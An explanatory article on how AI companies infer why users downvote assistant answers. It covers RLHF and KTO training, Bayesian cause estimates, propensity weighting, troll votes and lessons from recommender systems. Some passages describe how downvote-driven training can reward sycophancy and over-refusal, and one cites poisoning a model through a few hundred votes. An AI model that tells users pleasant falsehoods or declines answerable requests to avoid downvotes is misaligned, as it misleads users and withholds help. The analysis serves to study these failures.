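# Inferring the cause of unexplained negative feedback in deployed AI assistants

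## What a downvote records and what it leaves out

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs built on large language models. Most show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. A downvote is a thumbs-down, or an equivalent negative mark, on one answer. Users often leave one without a comment. With such an unexplained, or bare, downvote, the company that trains the assistant knows that somebody disliked the answer but has to guess why.

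Here, the cause of a downvote means whatever about the answer, the user or the situation led the user to give it. Companies train their models on these votes, so a wrong guess about the cause can change how the assistant treats everyone else.

### What the company receives

A vote usually arrives with a lot of context. Google's *Feedback*, the policy for its developer tool AI Studio, lists the prompts and responses, any uploaded files, the rating, any category or comment the user added, and technical details such as the model and its settings. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company stores the entire conversation related to a thumbs vote for up to five years. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on the whole conversation around a vote even if the user has opted out of training.

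After pressing "Bad response" in the Gemini app, a user can choose a reason from a list or write one, but doesn't have to. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* encourages users to give a reason because it helps the company understand the rating. The menu also limits which reasons users give. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and analysed the interface as it stood in May 2023, when a thumbs-down opened a text box with checkboxes modelled on the slogan "helpful, honest, and harmless". They argue that this design encourages quick, individual judgments of performance. A user annoyed by an accurate answer would presumably tick "not helpful" or leave the boxes blank.

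The record of a downvote also lacks some context. Anthropic removes the user's identity from the vote, does not combine it with the user's other conversations, and leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive. A reviewer may therefore see a summary of a document without the document. For US government customers, Microsoft collects no prompts or responses, and by default those users can send only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or an issue type from a preset list. None of these records shows whether the user read to the end, knew the subject, or had hoped for a different answer.

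### How one bit reaches training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of using human opinion to change a model. Reinforcement learning means letting a system try things, scoring the results, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Third, they have the language model write many answers and adjust it towards those the reward model rates highly. The rating serves as a reward signal, a number used in training to measure how good an answer was.

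Classic RLHF uses preferences from people who compare two answers to the same prompt. A downvote rates only one answer, but a reward model can learn from single ratings too. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one at Meta on heart emoji reactions. Each of their million training examples contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer, and a label of 1 if the user had reacted with a heart or 0 if not. The model estimates the probability of a heart for any answer, including answers that no user has rated.

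*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), about chat characters built on Meta's Llama models, describes the same kind of predictor for several reactions, downvotes among them. Write s = 1 if the reaction occurred and s = 0 if it did not, and let p be the predicted probability. Training then minimises

−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)],

which is large when the prediction was confident and wrong. Nothing in the expression depends on why the user reacted. The paper glosses a downvote as a sign of a "poor quality, inaccurate, or unhelpful response", which runs several faults together and places all of them in the answer. (Its developers ended up selecting training data with the predictors for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, and not with the one for downvotes.)

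A more direct method skips the reward model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single answers marked only "desirable" or "undesirable". For each stored answer, it compares the answer's probability under the model being trained with its probability under a reference copy. Training raises the ratio of the two for desirable answers and lowers it for undesirable ones. On models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, this matched or beat a leading method that needs pairs of answers. Lambert mentions thumbs votes as data that such a method could use without further processing.

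Votes can also matter without entering training. Before releasing a model, OpenAI looks at thumbs data in A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of a product. It has also used thumbs data as a reward signal. Although a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it doesn't record what the problem was.

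### Three questions inside one guess

A downvote doesn't record which part of the answer was at fault. A ten-paragraph reply may contain one wrong date, and when the assistant has searched the web or run code, the mistake may be in a step the user never saw. Working out which turn, action, word or property earned the praise or blame is called credit assignment, and it is much harder than noticing that a user is unhappy. In *TRACE* (2026), a plain language model with a one-line prompt identified every dissatisfied user in the evaluation set, while a purpose-built system found the step where the trouble began in 72.7% of cases, on a sample of only 60.

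*Which property of it was at fault?* The same paragraph can be false, long-winded, preachy or badly laid out. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) gives a rare breakdown of bare downvotes from a public website where an AI reviewer comments on research papers. Users downvoted 283 of 27,587 comments, and the site took written feedback only on a review as a whole. The researchers had an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers, sort the 283 by likely reason:

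| Likely reason for the downvote | Share |
|---|---|
| The comment flagged a problem that did not exist | 38.5% |
| The comment was correct, but the author dismissed it | 22.3% |
| Trivial nitpick | 17.3% |
| Unreasonable demand for more detail | 15.2% |
| Garbled text from converting the file | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 0.4% |

The researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand. But they told the judge to assess each comment only against the text of the paper, so the labels describe what was wrong with the comment and only suggest why the user downvoted it. A mistaken comment that an author downvoted because of its tone would still be counted in the top row.

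A downvote doesn't record whether the answer was at fault. On that website, more than a quarter of the downvotes reflected little or no fault in the model's answer. Some were for correct comments that authors dismissed, although the researchers found some of these comments minor, and others were for file-conversion errors, which are a fault of the product around the model. The user's taste can also be responsible. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan. In that study, a language model reviewed complaints from real conversations and judged that only 47.9% held a lesson for every future user with the same question. A human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of those verdicts.

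Company policy may also cause a complaint, since an assistant may refuse a request because its developer wants it to. *WildReward* (2026) reports users complaining after a model had correctly refused a sensitive question. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied implicit feedback, where satisfaction is inferred from behaviour such as rephrasing, correcting or leaving instead of from a rating. In two large collections of chats, refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as frequent before complaints as elsewhere. Poorly written prompts preceded complaints slightly more often than chance in one collection but not in the other. Most of the complaints in those chats were therefore probably about a bad answer. Even rare cases can do damage, however, if a reward model generalises from them. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes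 gave low scores to valid refusals, and that filtering the training data barely helped.

### The guess as a calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts these considerations together:

P(cause | downvote, conversation) ∝ P(downvote | cause) × P(cause | conversation)

The vertical bar means "given". The last term, the prior, is how probable each candidate cause was before the vote, judging from the conversation alone. The middle term is how often users downvote when that cause is present. It depends on voting propensity, the probability that a user in a given state casts a vote at all. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying the two terms for each candidate and dividing each product by the total gives probabilities that add up to one. This version makes the simplifying assumption that, once the cause is known, the rest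 of the conversation doesn't affect the chance of a downvote.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to assess a plan for a café. The assistant replies at length that the café will probably lose money, and the user presses thumbs-down. Suppose exactly one of four candidate explanations applies, although a real answer can be both wrong and too long. The numbers below are invented.

| Candidate cause | Prior | Downvote rate | Product | Probability after the downvote |
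|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 34% |
| Excess length | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 17% |
| Unwelcome truth | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 45% |
| None of these | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 4% |

Factual errors draw downvotes at the highest rate, but an unwelcome truth is the most likely cause of a given downvote because unwelcome truths were twice as common before any downvotes were counted. Someone who compared only the downvote rates would wrongly conclude that a factual error was the most likely cause.

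The products add up to 0.089, so users would downvote about 9% of such answers. That is far above the 1% on the paper-review website, but dividing all four rates by the same number would leave the final column unchanged. The result is much more sensitive to the priors. Raising the prior for a factual error from 0.10 to 0.15, and lowering the prior for "none of these" by the same amount, makes error the most likely cause, at 43% compared with 39% for the next most likely.

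Few real figures are available to replace the invented ones. In *WildFeedback* (2024), expert annotators recorded why users in logged chats were dissatisfied. They found mostly factual inaccuracies and requests for revision, and far fewer complaints about style. These findings describe causes among complaints, so they correspond to the final column of the table and cannot fill in the priors. They also come from people who put their complaint into words, which someone who leaves only a downvote does not do.

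### What one more message would change

If the user writes again after voting, the same rule applies to that message, with the final column above as the new prior. For example, the user might write "Give me that in three sentences" or "That's wrong". The chances of each message are again invented.

| Candidate cause | Chance of "three sentences" | Probability after it | Chance of "That's wrong" | Probability after it |
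|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 0.02 | 8% | 0.40 | 49% |
| Excess length | 0.40 | 79% | 0.02 | 1% |
| Unwelcome truth | 0.02 | 11% | 0.30 | 49% |
| None of these | 0.05 | 3% | 0.05 | 1% |

The request for three sentences means the cause was almost certainly length, which had stood at 17%. "That's wrong" is less informative. It rules out length, but people say it both about mistakes and about things they would rather not hear, so error and unwelcome truth end up equally likely. Checking the café's figures would show which it was. If the figures are correct, error is ruled out and the probability of unwelcome truth rises to 96%.

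### Why the guess matters

These causes call for different responses. A factual error needs correcting, and an overlong answer needs shortening. A garbled file is a problem for software engineers to fix, while a wish for vegan recipes is something to remember about one user. An accurate but unwelcome assessment may need a gentler tone, but its content should stay the same, as should a correct refusal.

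Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how leaving out the reason for negative feedback affects a model's ability to correct a wrong answer. They planted a single error in each of several hundred good answers, then asked two models to repair the answers with different amounts of help. An LLM judge checked the repairs.

| What the model received | Larger model's success | Smaller model's success |
|---|---|---|
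| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Word that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A description of the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| The solution | 95.6% | 80.8% |

So even one bit of feedback helps, though much less than an explanation. However, the experiment tested it under favorable conditions, because every answer contained an error and every complaint was justified, which may not be true of real downvotes.

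Training can also make downvotes rarer without any guess about their cause. A reward model for downvotes would give the café answer a score of about 0.089, the sum over all four causes, without showing how much each contributed. Lambert makes the general point that modelling preferences at best compresses many dimensions into a single number. If a repaired answer draws downvotes at the 0.01 rate of "none of these", correcting every factual error would cut the downvote rate from 8.9% to 6.0%. Replacing every unwelcome truth with something pleasant would instead cut it to 5.1%.

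The second change is therefore better if downvotes are the only measure. It is an example of a spurious lesson, a change in behaviour that lowers downvotes without fixing what caused them. This one is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. Another is over-refusal, declining requests that the assistant should have answered. A model could learn to over-refuse if downvotes cluster on a difficult subject and declining to discuss it draws fewer.

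## Who votes, and what moves them to vote

The café calculation used invented downvote rates. Real rates depend on how likely users are to vote, and that likelihood is usually tiny. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's assistant received a heart. The hearts clustered in a few kinds of chat, such as emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left one to end a conversation warmly.

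Written feedback is scarce too. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that under 4% of the roughly one million ChatGPT conversations the WildFeedback researchers searched contained any.

The people who vote differ from those who don't. This is a bigger problem than how rarely people vote, because a product with millions of users still collects plenty of votes.

### Weighting the votes

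Suppose an assistant has 1,000 conversations, each with a different user. Of these users, 100 are dissatisfied and 10% of them vote, while 900 are satisfied and 1% of them vote. Assume that dissatisfied voters always press thumbs-down, satisfied voters always press thumbs-up, and the vote counts exactly match their averages.

| Users | Number | Chance of voting | Votes | Weight of each vote | Weighted total |
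|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied | 100 | 10% | 10 down | 10 | 100 |
| Satisfied | 900 | 1% | 9 up | 100 | 900 |

Ten of the 19 votes are downvotes, so anyone who takes the votes at face value will conclude that 53% of users are dissatisfied, when only 10% are. Weighting each vote by 1 divided by the voter's propensity to vote corrects this. Each dissatisfied voter then represents 10 dissatisfied users, and each satisfied voter represents 100 satisfied users, so the weighted share of dissatisfied users is 100 / (100 + 900), or 10%.

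This makes the estimate noisier. If six satisfied users had happened to vote instead of nine, the same calculation would give 100 / 700, or 14%.

A worse difficulty is that the company doesn't know the propensities. It knows that there were 1,000 conversations, 10 downvotes and 9 upvotes, and very different situations would produce those numbers:

| Dissatisfied users | Their chance of voting | Satisfied users | Their chance of voting |
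|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 900 | 1% |
| 500 | 2% | 500 | 1.8% |
| 900 | 1.1% | 100 | 9% |

Collecting more votes would not help, because all three situations would still match the log if every count were a thousand times larger. The company needs one fact from outside the log. If it knew that dissatisfied users vote 10% of the time, it could divide their 10 votes by 0.10 to get 100 dissatisfied users, which would leave 900 satisfied ones. It could also ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied. If 10% said no, the company could calculate both propensities to vote (10 out of 100 for dissatisfied users and 9 out of 900 for satisfied users) and use them to weight later votes as long as voting habits stayed the same.

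### Ratings that are missing not at random

Researchers studying recommender systems, which suggest songs, films or products, worked on this problem long before chat assistants had thumbs buttons. They borrowed a distinction from statistics. Data are "missing at random" if the chance that a value is missing depends only on things that were observed. If people's opinion of a song affects whether they rate it, the missing ratings break that condition and are "missing not at random".

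*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2007) tested this assumption on Yahoo's internet radio service. The researchers asked users to rate ten randomly chosen songs and compared the results with ratings the same people had chosen to give. High ratings were many times more common among the voluntary ratings. About 65% of users said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

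The researchers used the two sets of ratings to estimate how likely a user was to have rated a song, given what the user thought of it. The chance was 1.4% for one-star songs, 1.1% for two-star songs, 2.7% for three-star songs, 6.3% for four-star songs and 22.5% for five-star songs. Satisfied users are over-represented here, the reverse of the example above. This is partly because listeners could steer the station towards music they liked, so they seldom heard songs they would have rated badly.

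Chatbot users vote on answers they have already seen, so what music listeners said about rating songs they had heard may be a better guide. Of these listeners, 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. If chat users behave similarly, mild complaints such as wordiness will be under-represented among downvotes.

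Allowing for these propensities cut the average error in predicting ratings from 1.21 stars to 0.71 when the propensities were estimated from 400 other users who had rated random songs. When the model had to learn the propensities along with everything else, its error was lower than that of a model that ignored the problem, but still well above 0.71. It tended to treat almost all the missing ratings as two-star ratings.

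Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought the weighting method to this field from causal inference, where researchers use it to estimate the effects of medical treatments. Let N be the number of all user–item pairs, P the probability that a particular pair has a rating, and "error" the gap between a system's prediction and the user's true rating. The estimate of the system's average error is

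(1/N) × the sum, over the rated pairs only, of error / P.

A pair contributes error / P with probability P and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is P × error / P, which is the error. The estimate is therefore right on average if every P is correct and none is zero. The second condition matters for chatbots because no weight can make up for a kind of user who never votes.

Wrong propensities bias the estimate, but they can still be better than none. In the example of 1,000 conversations, a company that overestimated the satisfied users' propensity at 2% would conclude that 18% of users were dissatisfied, which is much closer to the truth than the unweighted 53%. In simulations by Schnabel and colleagues, weighting the ratings never did worse than leaving them unweighted, even when the propensities were poorly estimated.

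On the Yahoo data, weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989, using a small part of the random ratings to estimate P. For a second dataset, on coat shopping, the researchers estimated P without any random ratings, using details such as the shopper's age, gender and location and the coat's colour. The error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093. This approach assumes that among similar shoppers looking at similar coats, opinion doesn't affect who gives a rating. But opinion is presumably the main thing that affects who presses a thumbs-down button.

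Later recommender systems have used a few random ratings to correct their estimates of P, but *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) notes that such ratings are costly and scarce. An AI company could get the equivalent by surveying random users, but many would ignore the survey, so the respondents would again be self-selected.

### Why dissatisfied users stay silent

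Even a company that correctly estimated the number of dissatisfied users could be wrong about what bothered them. Suppose that, of 100 dissatisfied users, 50 got a false answer and vote 18% of the time, while the other 50 got a vague answer and vote 2% of the time. The first group casts nine downvotes and the second casts one. Dividing the ten downvotes by the average voting rate of 10% gives the correct total of 100 dissatisfied users. But false answers account for 90% of the downvotes, even though only half of the dissatisfied users got one. Correcting this would require a separate weight for each cause, and a downvote without a comment doesn't record its cause.

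How far the real distribution is distorted depends on what users are unhappy about and how strongly each complaint moves them to vote. *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives some early figures on what users are unhappy about. In the study, 107 paid participants reviewed their recent ChatGPT conversations, picked out answers that had disappointed them, and said why. The model was GPT-3.5, so the share of each complaint is weak evidence about current assistants.

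| Complaint | Share of complaints | Average severity (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Misread what the user wanted | 32% | 5.6 |
| Too general or unoriginal | 20% | 5.1 |
| Poor format, length or tone | 20% | 6.1 |
| Inaccurate or inconsistent | 16% | 6.5 |
| Refused or avoided the question | 5% | 6.4 |
| Hard to see the reasoning | 5% | 4.8 |
| Unethical, harmful or biased | 1% | 6.3 |

The study didn't measure votes, but if users voted in proportion to these severity scores, inaccuracy would account for 18% of downvotes instead of 16%, and the other shares would barely change. So a distortion as large as the one in the invented example above would require something that affects voting much more strongly than severity does under this assumption.

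The effort of giving feedback could influence who votes. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. The participants mostly repeated the request, started a new chat, tried another model or did the work themselves. Several said they could tell an answer was bad but found it hard to explain why. Others had learned that corrections often failed, or that checking whether the model had followed one took too long. The researchers conclude that for many users, good feedback takes more effort than it is worth. The interviews were mainly about written corrections. A thumbs-down takes much less effort, but it doesn't fix the current answer.

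In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues had twenty people use ChatGPT and a modified interface designed to make feedback easier. The modified interface let people comment on highlighted passages and could prompt them to clarify vague complaints. With it, the share of feedback messages that specified what to change rose from 66% to 91%, and the messages more than doubled in length. But participants didn't rate themselves as significantly more productive, and some found the new interface more demanding. Since the interface had such a large effect on what people wrote, a company should probably measure again how likely users are to vote whenever it redesigns its feedback buttons.

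Unhappy users may also leave. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students using ChatGPT, found that openly frustrated messages were among the strongest predictors that a student would stop engaging. Other users carry on without complaining. For *ThoughtTrace* (2026), Jin, Li and colleagues asked people to write down their private reactions while they chatted. One of them, preparing for a conference trip, found a travel checklist too generic but asked for a more structured version without saying so.

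See and Manning (2021) found that some kinds of dissatisfaction with a chatbot depended on the user's own attitudes and on earlier complaints that the chatbot had not dealt with. A user who downvotes one answer may therefore be reacting partly to an earlier one.

### Groups that vote differently

All five of the inexperienced users whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed tended to give up when a conversation went wrong, because they didn't know they could give feedback. One said that ChatGPT had never asked for any. Weighting can't correct for users like these, whose chance of giving feedback is effectively zero. Kim and colleagues similarly found that people who knew little about language models more often repeated their prompt or did nothing about a bad answer. Neither study counted thumbs votes by group, so both are more direct evidence of a difference in effort and awareness than of a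 difference in voting.

Differences in voting rates would matter even if every group were equally satisfied. Suppose two groups each have 500 users, 50 of them dissatisfied, but dissatisfied users vote 16% of the time in the first group and 4% in the second. The first group casts eight downvotes and the second casts two. A reward model trained on those votes could learn that answers in the first group's language, or on its favourite subjects, are four times as likely to be bad. Comparing two versions of the assistant within each group would avoid this error, as long as the new version didn't change how readily people voted.

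### What eBay's star ratings measured

A vote can accurately reflect whether the user was satisfied with an answer without measuring the answer's quality. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were most satisfied with genuine answers, but they preferred made-up answers to refusals. Ratings can also reflect things other than the answer.

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) examines ratings from eBay, which translated product titles from English into Spanish and let visitors rate each translation from one to five stars. eBay had collected about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the translations again, their average scores had almost no correlation with the users' (−0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

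The experts didn't agree with one another very well either, so the task was hard. But when three other experts only had to accept or reject individual user ratings, they accepted just 42%, and they tended to accept the high ones and reject the low ones. This is a problem for learning from downvotes. Users gave the translated title for a packet of bean seeds one star, while experts gave it 4.66. The researchers suggest that a rating might have reflected the photograph, the product or the whole purchase.

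The company also had implicit feedback from its search engine. When a shopper typed a query in Spanish and clicked on a product, the researchers assumed that a good translation of the product's title would contain the shopper's words. This gave them a reward signal for individual words. They trained translation models on both kinds of feedback and evaluated them using BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, and query recall, which measures how many of the shopper's search words appear in the translated title.

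| Training | BLEU | Query recall |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, which had seen no product titles | 28.4 | 46.0 |
| Star ratings as the reward | 28.2 | – |
| The same ratings, shuffled at random | 28.2 | – |
| Imitating all the rated translations, ignoring the stars | 34.5 | 62.9 |
| Imitating only the five-star translations | 34.4 | – |
| Imitating all the clicked translations, ignoring the queries | 34.4 | 63.2 |
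| Rewarding words that match the query | 34.5 | 68.1 |

Training on the star ratings worked no better than training on noise. Imitating all the translations helped the model as much as imitating only the five-star ones, so the improvement came from seeing product titles rather than from the ratings.

The search signal did help, though less than a comparison with the starting model implies. Most of the rise in query recall, from 46 to about 63, also came from exposure to product titles. Rewarding matching words added another five points, but query recall was the measure being rewarded, and the reward added almost nothing in BLEU. Still, the change in the titles plausibly helps shoppers. The search signal had two advantages over the star ratings. Shoppers were trying to find a product and did not have to judge a translation, and the reward applied to particular words instead of the whole title.

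The star ratings carried almost no usable information about translation quality. Propensity weighting would not have fixed this, because it corrects for who votes.

### Hostile votes

Some users vote dishonestly. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies how much damage these "trolls" can do to a small model that learns from users which messages are safe. In the simulations, half of the users were helpers, who labelled every message correctly, and half were trolls. One kind of troll gave the wrong label about 80% of the time. Another kind sent only unsafe messages, written to be hard to recognise as unsafe, and marked them as safe.

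To find the trolls, the researchers trained models on part of the data and compared the models' predictions with the remaining labels. They then discarded labels that didn't match the predictions, users with too many mismatches, or both. With helpers alone, the final model's error rate was 4%.

| Filter | Error with trolls who give wrong labels | Error with trolls who mark unsafe messages as safe |
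|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Discard suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Discard both | 12% | 28% |
| Discard exactly the trolls' labels | 8% | 5% |

A user's whole record helps identify trolls because they tend to troll repeatedly. But every filter made matters worse against the second kind of troll. These trolls supplied most of the unsafe messages in the data, so the filtering models probably learned that such messages were safe and treated the honest labels as suspicious.

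Half is a pessimistic guess at the share of trolls, but some real users do behave badly. When Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online, paid reviewers judged 31% of a sample of users' messages poor quality, and 42% of those rude or inappropriate. Attackers also may not need large numbers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that people with only ordinary access to a feedback button could change a model's behaviour for all its users with only hundreds of votes, even when other users voted honestly.

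Filtering by user could throw out the votes of honest users with unusual standards along with those of trolls, because both groups would often disagree with the predictions. The filter also needs several votes from the same person, about ten in these simulations, but most users of an assistant cast few or none. It also requires linking each user's votes together, so Anthropic would have to run it before removing users' identities.

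## What recommender systems learned from dislikes

Recommender systems also have to guess why someone disliked an item. Someone who presses "dislike" on a cooking video may be uninterested in cooking, dislike the presenter, find the video badly made, have seen three like it that morning, or want something quieter before bed. The system should show fewer cooking videos to someone uninterested in cooking, but someone who was just tired might enjoy the same video tomorrow.

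Users expect a dislike to affect more than one item. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people try to shape their feeds, 21 participants had marked posts as "Not interested", mostly to stop similar content from appearing. It is hard to work out which kind of similarity they had in mind.

### How one dislike spreads

Many recommenders represent each item and each user as a vector, a list of numbers learned from people's behaviour. Items that appeal to the same people end up with similar vectors. To score an item for a user, the system multiplies their two vectors number by number and adds up the results, an operation called the dot product.

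*ELIXIR* (Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) gives the example of Alice, an imaginary user who gets a recommendation for *Fight Club*. The system chose it because she liked three similar films: *Seven Years in Tibet* also stars Brad Pitt, *The Prestige* also has a surprise ending, and *Pulp Fiction* is also violent. Alice loves Brad Pitt and surprise endings, but she hates violence and liked *Pulp Fiction* in spite of it. She therefore presses "dislike" on *Fight Club*.

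Suppose each vector has three numbers, for Brad Pitt, surprise endings and violence. (Real vectors are longer and their numbers have no labels.) *Fight Club* is (1, 1, 1). Alice's vector, the sum of the vectors for the three films she liked, is also (1, 1, 1). A simple way to learn from her dislike is to subtract half of the film's vector from hers, which leaves (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

More generally, let s be the user's vector, v the disliked item's vector, w the vector of any other item, and η the size of the step. The other item's score changes from s·w to

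s·w − η(v·w).

The drop is proportional to v·w, which measures how similar the two items are. The table shows how the drop for three other films depends on which features the system uses to measure similarity.

| Features that count | Gentle Brad Pitt drama | Gentle mystery with a twist | Violent thriller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the dislike | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
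| Cast only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Violence only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Alice would want the bottom row, but her dislike doesn't indicate that. If all three features count, the thriller still ties with the films she would enjoy.

Engineers usually choose the data and the formula rather than the individual features, and these choices determine which items count as similar. If the vectors come from records of who watched what, the system will apply a dislike caused by bad sound to other videos with the same audience, even those with good sound.

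### When a low rating works like a high one

Some standard methods can't distinguish a lone dislike from a lone like. *Fifty Shades of Ratings* (Frolov and Oseledets, 2016) examines matrix factorisation, which compresses a large table of ratings into vectors and uses them to predict the missing ratings. The version it analyses counts a missing rating as zero, so two stars is still a positive number. If a new user has rated only *Scarface*, changing that rating from five stars to two multiplies every predicted score by 0.4 without changing their order, so the user gets the same recommendations either way.

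Looking for users with similar tastes can fail in the same way. In the researchers' example, a new user, Tom, has given *Scarface* two stars, and the system must recommend either *Toy Story* or *The Godfather*.

| User | *Scarface* | *Toy Story* | *The Godfather* | Similarity to Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.32 |
| B | 4 | – | 5 | 0.62 |
| C | 2 | 5 | – | 0.37 |
| Prediction for Tom | | 2.6 | 3.1 | |

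Users A and C disliked *Scarface* as much as Tom did, and both loved *Toy Story*. But the system recommends *The Godfather* because it treats B as the closest match. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The only nonzero entry in Tom's vector is his *Scarface* rating, so the size of that rating cancels out of the formula. His similarity to another user then depends only on how large that user's *Scarface* rating is relative to the length of their whole vector. The predictions would be identical if Tom had given the film five stars.

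Recommending the least similar films would not work well either. Those films probably have nothing to do with Tom's tastes, and it is unclear whether a three-star rating should count as a like or a dislike.

Frolov and Oseledets instead treated each rating value as a separate category, in a three-dimensional table of users, films and ratings. Their model could then learn what people who gave *Scarface* two stars tend to enjoy, and it suggested films such as *Toy Story*. After a single low rating, it put disliked films near the top of its list less often than two standard factorisation methods did.

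The usual tests had not detected this weakness because they scored a list with three liked films and seven disliked ones the same as a list with three liked films and seven unrated ones. On those tests, recommending the most popular films to everyone scored very well for new users with one low rating, although it often put disliked films first.

Even so, the new model could learn only the typical reason for a dislike. If most people who gave *Scarface* two stars dislike crime films, the model would also recommend *Toy Story* to a crime fan whose only complaint was the lead actor.

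### Training a system on what not to recommend

Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, added dislikes to the training of a Google recommender that serves billions of users. The model turns a user's recent history into a vector s and gives each item y a probability of being recommended:

p(y | s) = exp(s·v_y) / Σ exp(s·v_j),

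where v_y is the item's vector and the sum runs over all items. Training then minimises

−Σ r log p − Σ w log(1 − p).

The first sum covers items with positive feedback and the second covers items with negative feedback. The weights r and w set how much each piece of feedback counts.

Using only the log p term, with a negative weight for disliked items, would be simpler but can make training unstable. The slope of that term is proportional to 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero, when the model has almost stopped recommending the item. The slope of −log(1 − p) is 1/(1 − p), which stays close to 1 when p is near zero. Lowering p also moves s away from the disliked item's vector, so the dislike affects similar items much as it did for Alice.

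The researchers tried three ways of using dislikes on the product's homepage and compared each with a model that ignored them.

| Use of dislikes | Change in dislike rate |
|---|---|
| As an input to the model only | −0.34% (not significant) |
| Removing disliked items from the user's history | −0.84% |
| As an input and in the training objective | −2.44% |

With the new objective, repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.6%. The number of users who dismissed a recommendation fell by 2.05%, while the number of viewers fell by only 0.14%. The model had not trained on dismissals, so it probably did more than find videos on which people don't press "dislike".

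To measure how strongly the model responded to a dislike, the researchers simulated users each going through 50 recommended items. In one version the user watched the last item for a long time, and in the other the user also disliked it after the long watch. The researchers then compared the shares of the next recommendations that came from the same creator and from the same cluster of content. Using dislikes only as an input cut both shares by about 23%. Adding them to the training objective cut the content share by 61% and the creator share by 64%.

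The live effects were much smaller, presumably in part because later stages of the product already responded to dislikes. The simulation also can't show whether the response was appropriate, since the simulated users had no reason for disliking anything. The model reduced similar content and the same creator's videos by almost the same amount. A user who objected only to the creator would probably have wanted much of the content they lost.

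### Did YouTube's buttons work?

In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published *Does this button work?*, a test of YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four groups, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube that, when pressed, sent the site one of its own feedback signals. In a placebo group the button sent nothing, and the last group had no button.

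The researchers counted "bad recommendations", meaning videos too similar to one the user had already rejected. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs of videos. The table shows how many bad recommendations each signal prevented, compared with the placebo group.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
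| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

These figures cover pairs that an early version of Mozilla's software had picked out for checking. Bad recommendations were less common overall, at about 2.3% in the placebo group, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*.

One participant removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week and what happened to her bones. For the next three months, YouTube kept recommending similar medical stories, such as one about a student who ate 108 gummy antacids. Mozilla counted such recommendations as failures. Deccan Herald's *YouTube's dislike button rarely shifts recommendations, researchers say* quotes a YouTube spokesperson as replying that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. The dispute is partly about what a dislike means. If the participant objected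 only to that one video, recommending the others was not a failure.

"Don't recommend channel" is much less ambiguous, but it didn't always work. The rejected video's channel supplied about 0.4% of later recommendations in the placebo group and 0.1% in the group whose button sent this signal. Some users in the second group may have gone back to the channel themselves, although Mozilla doubted that this explained every case.

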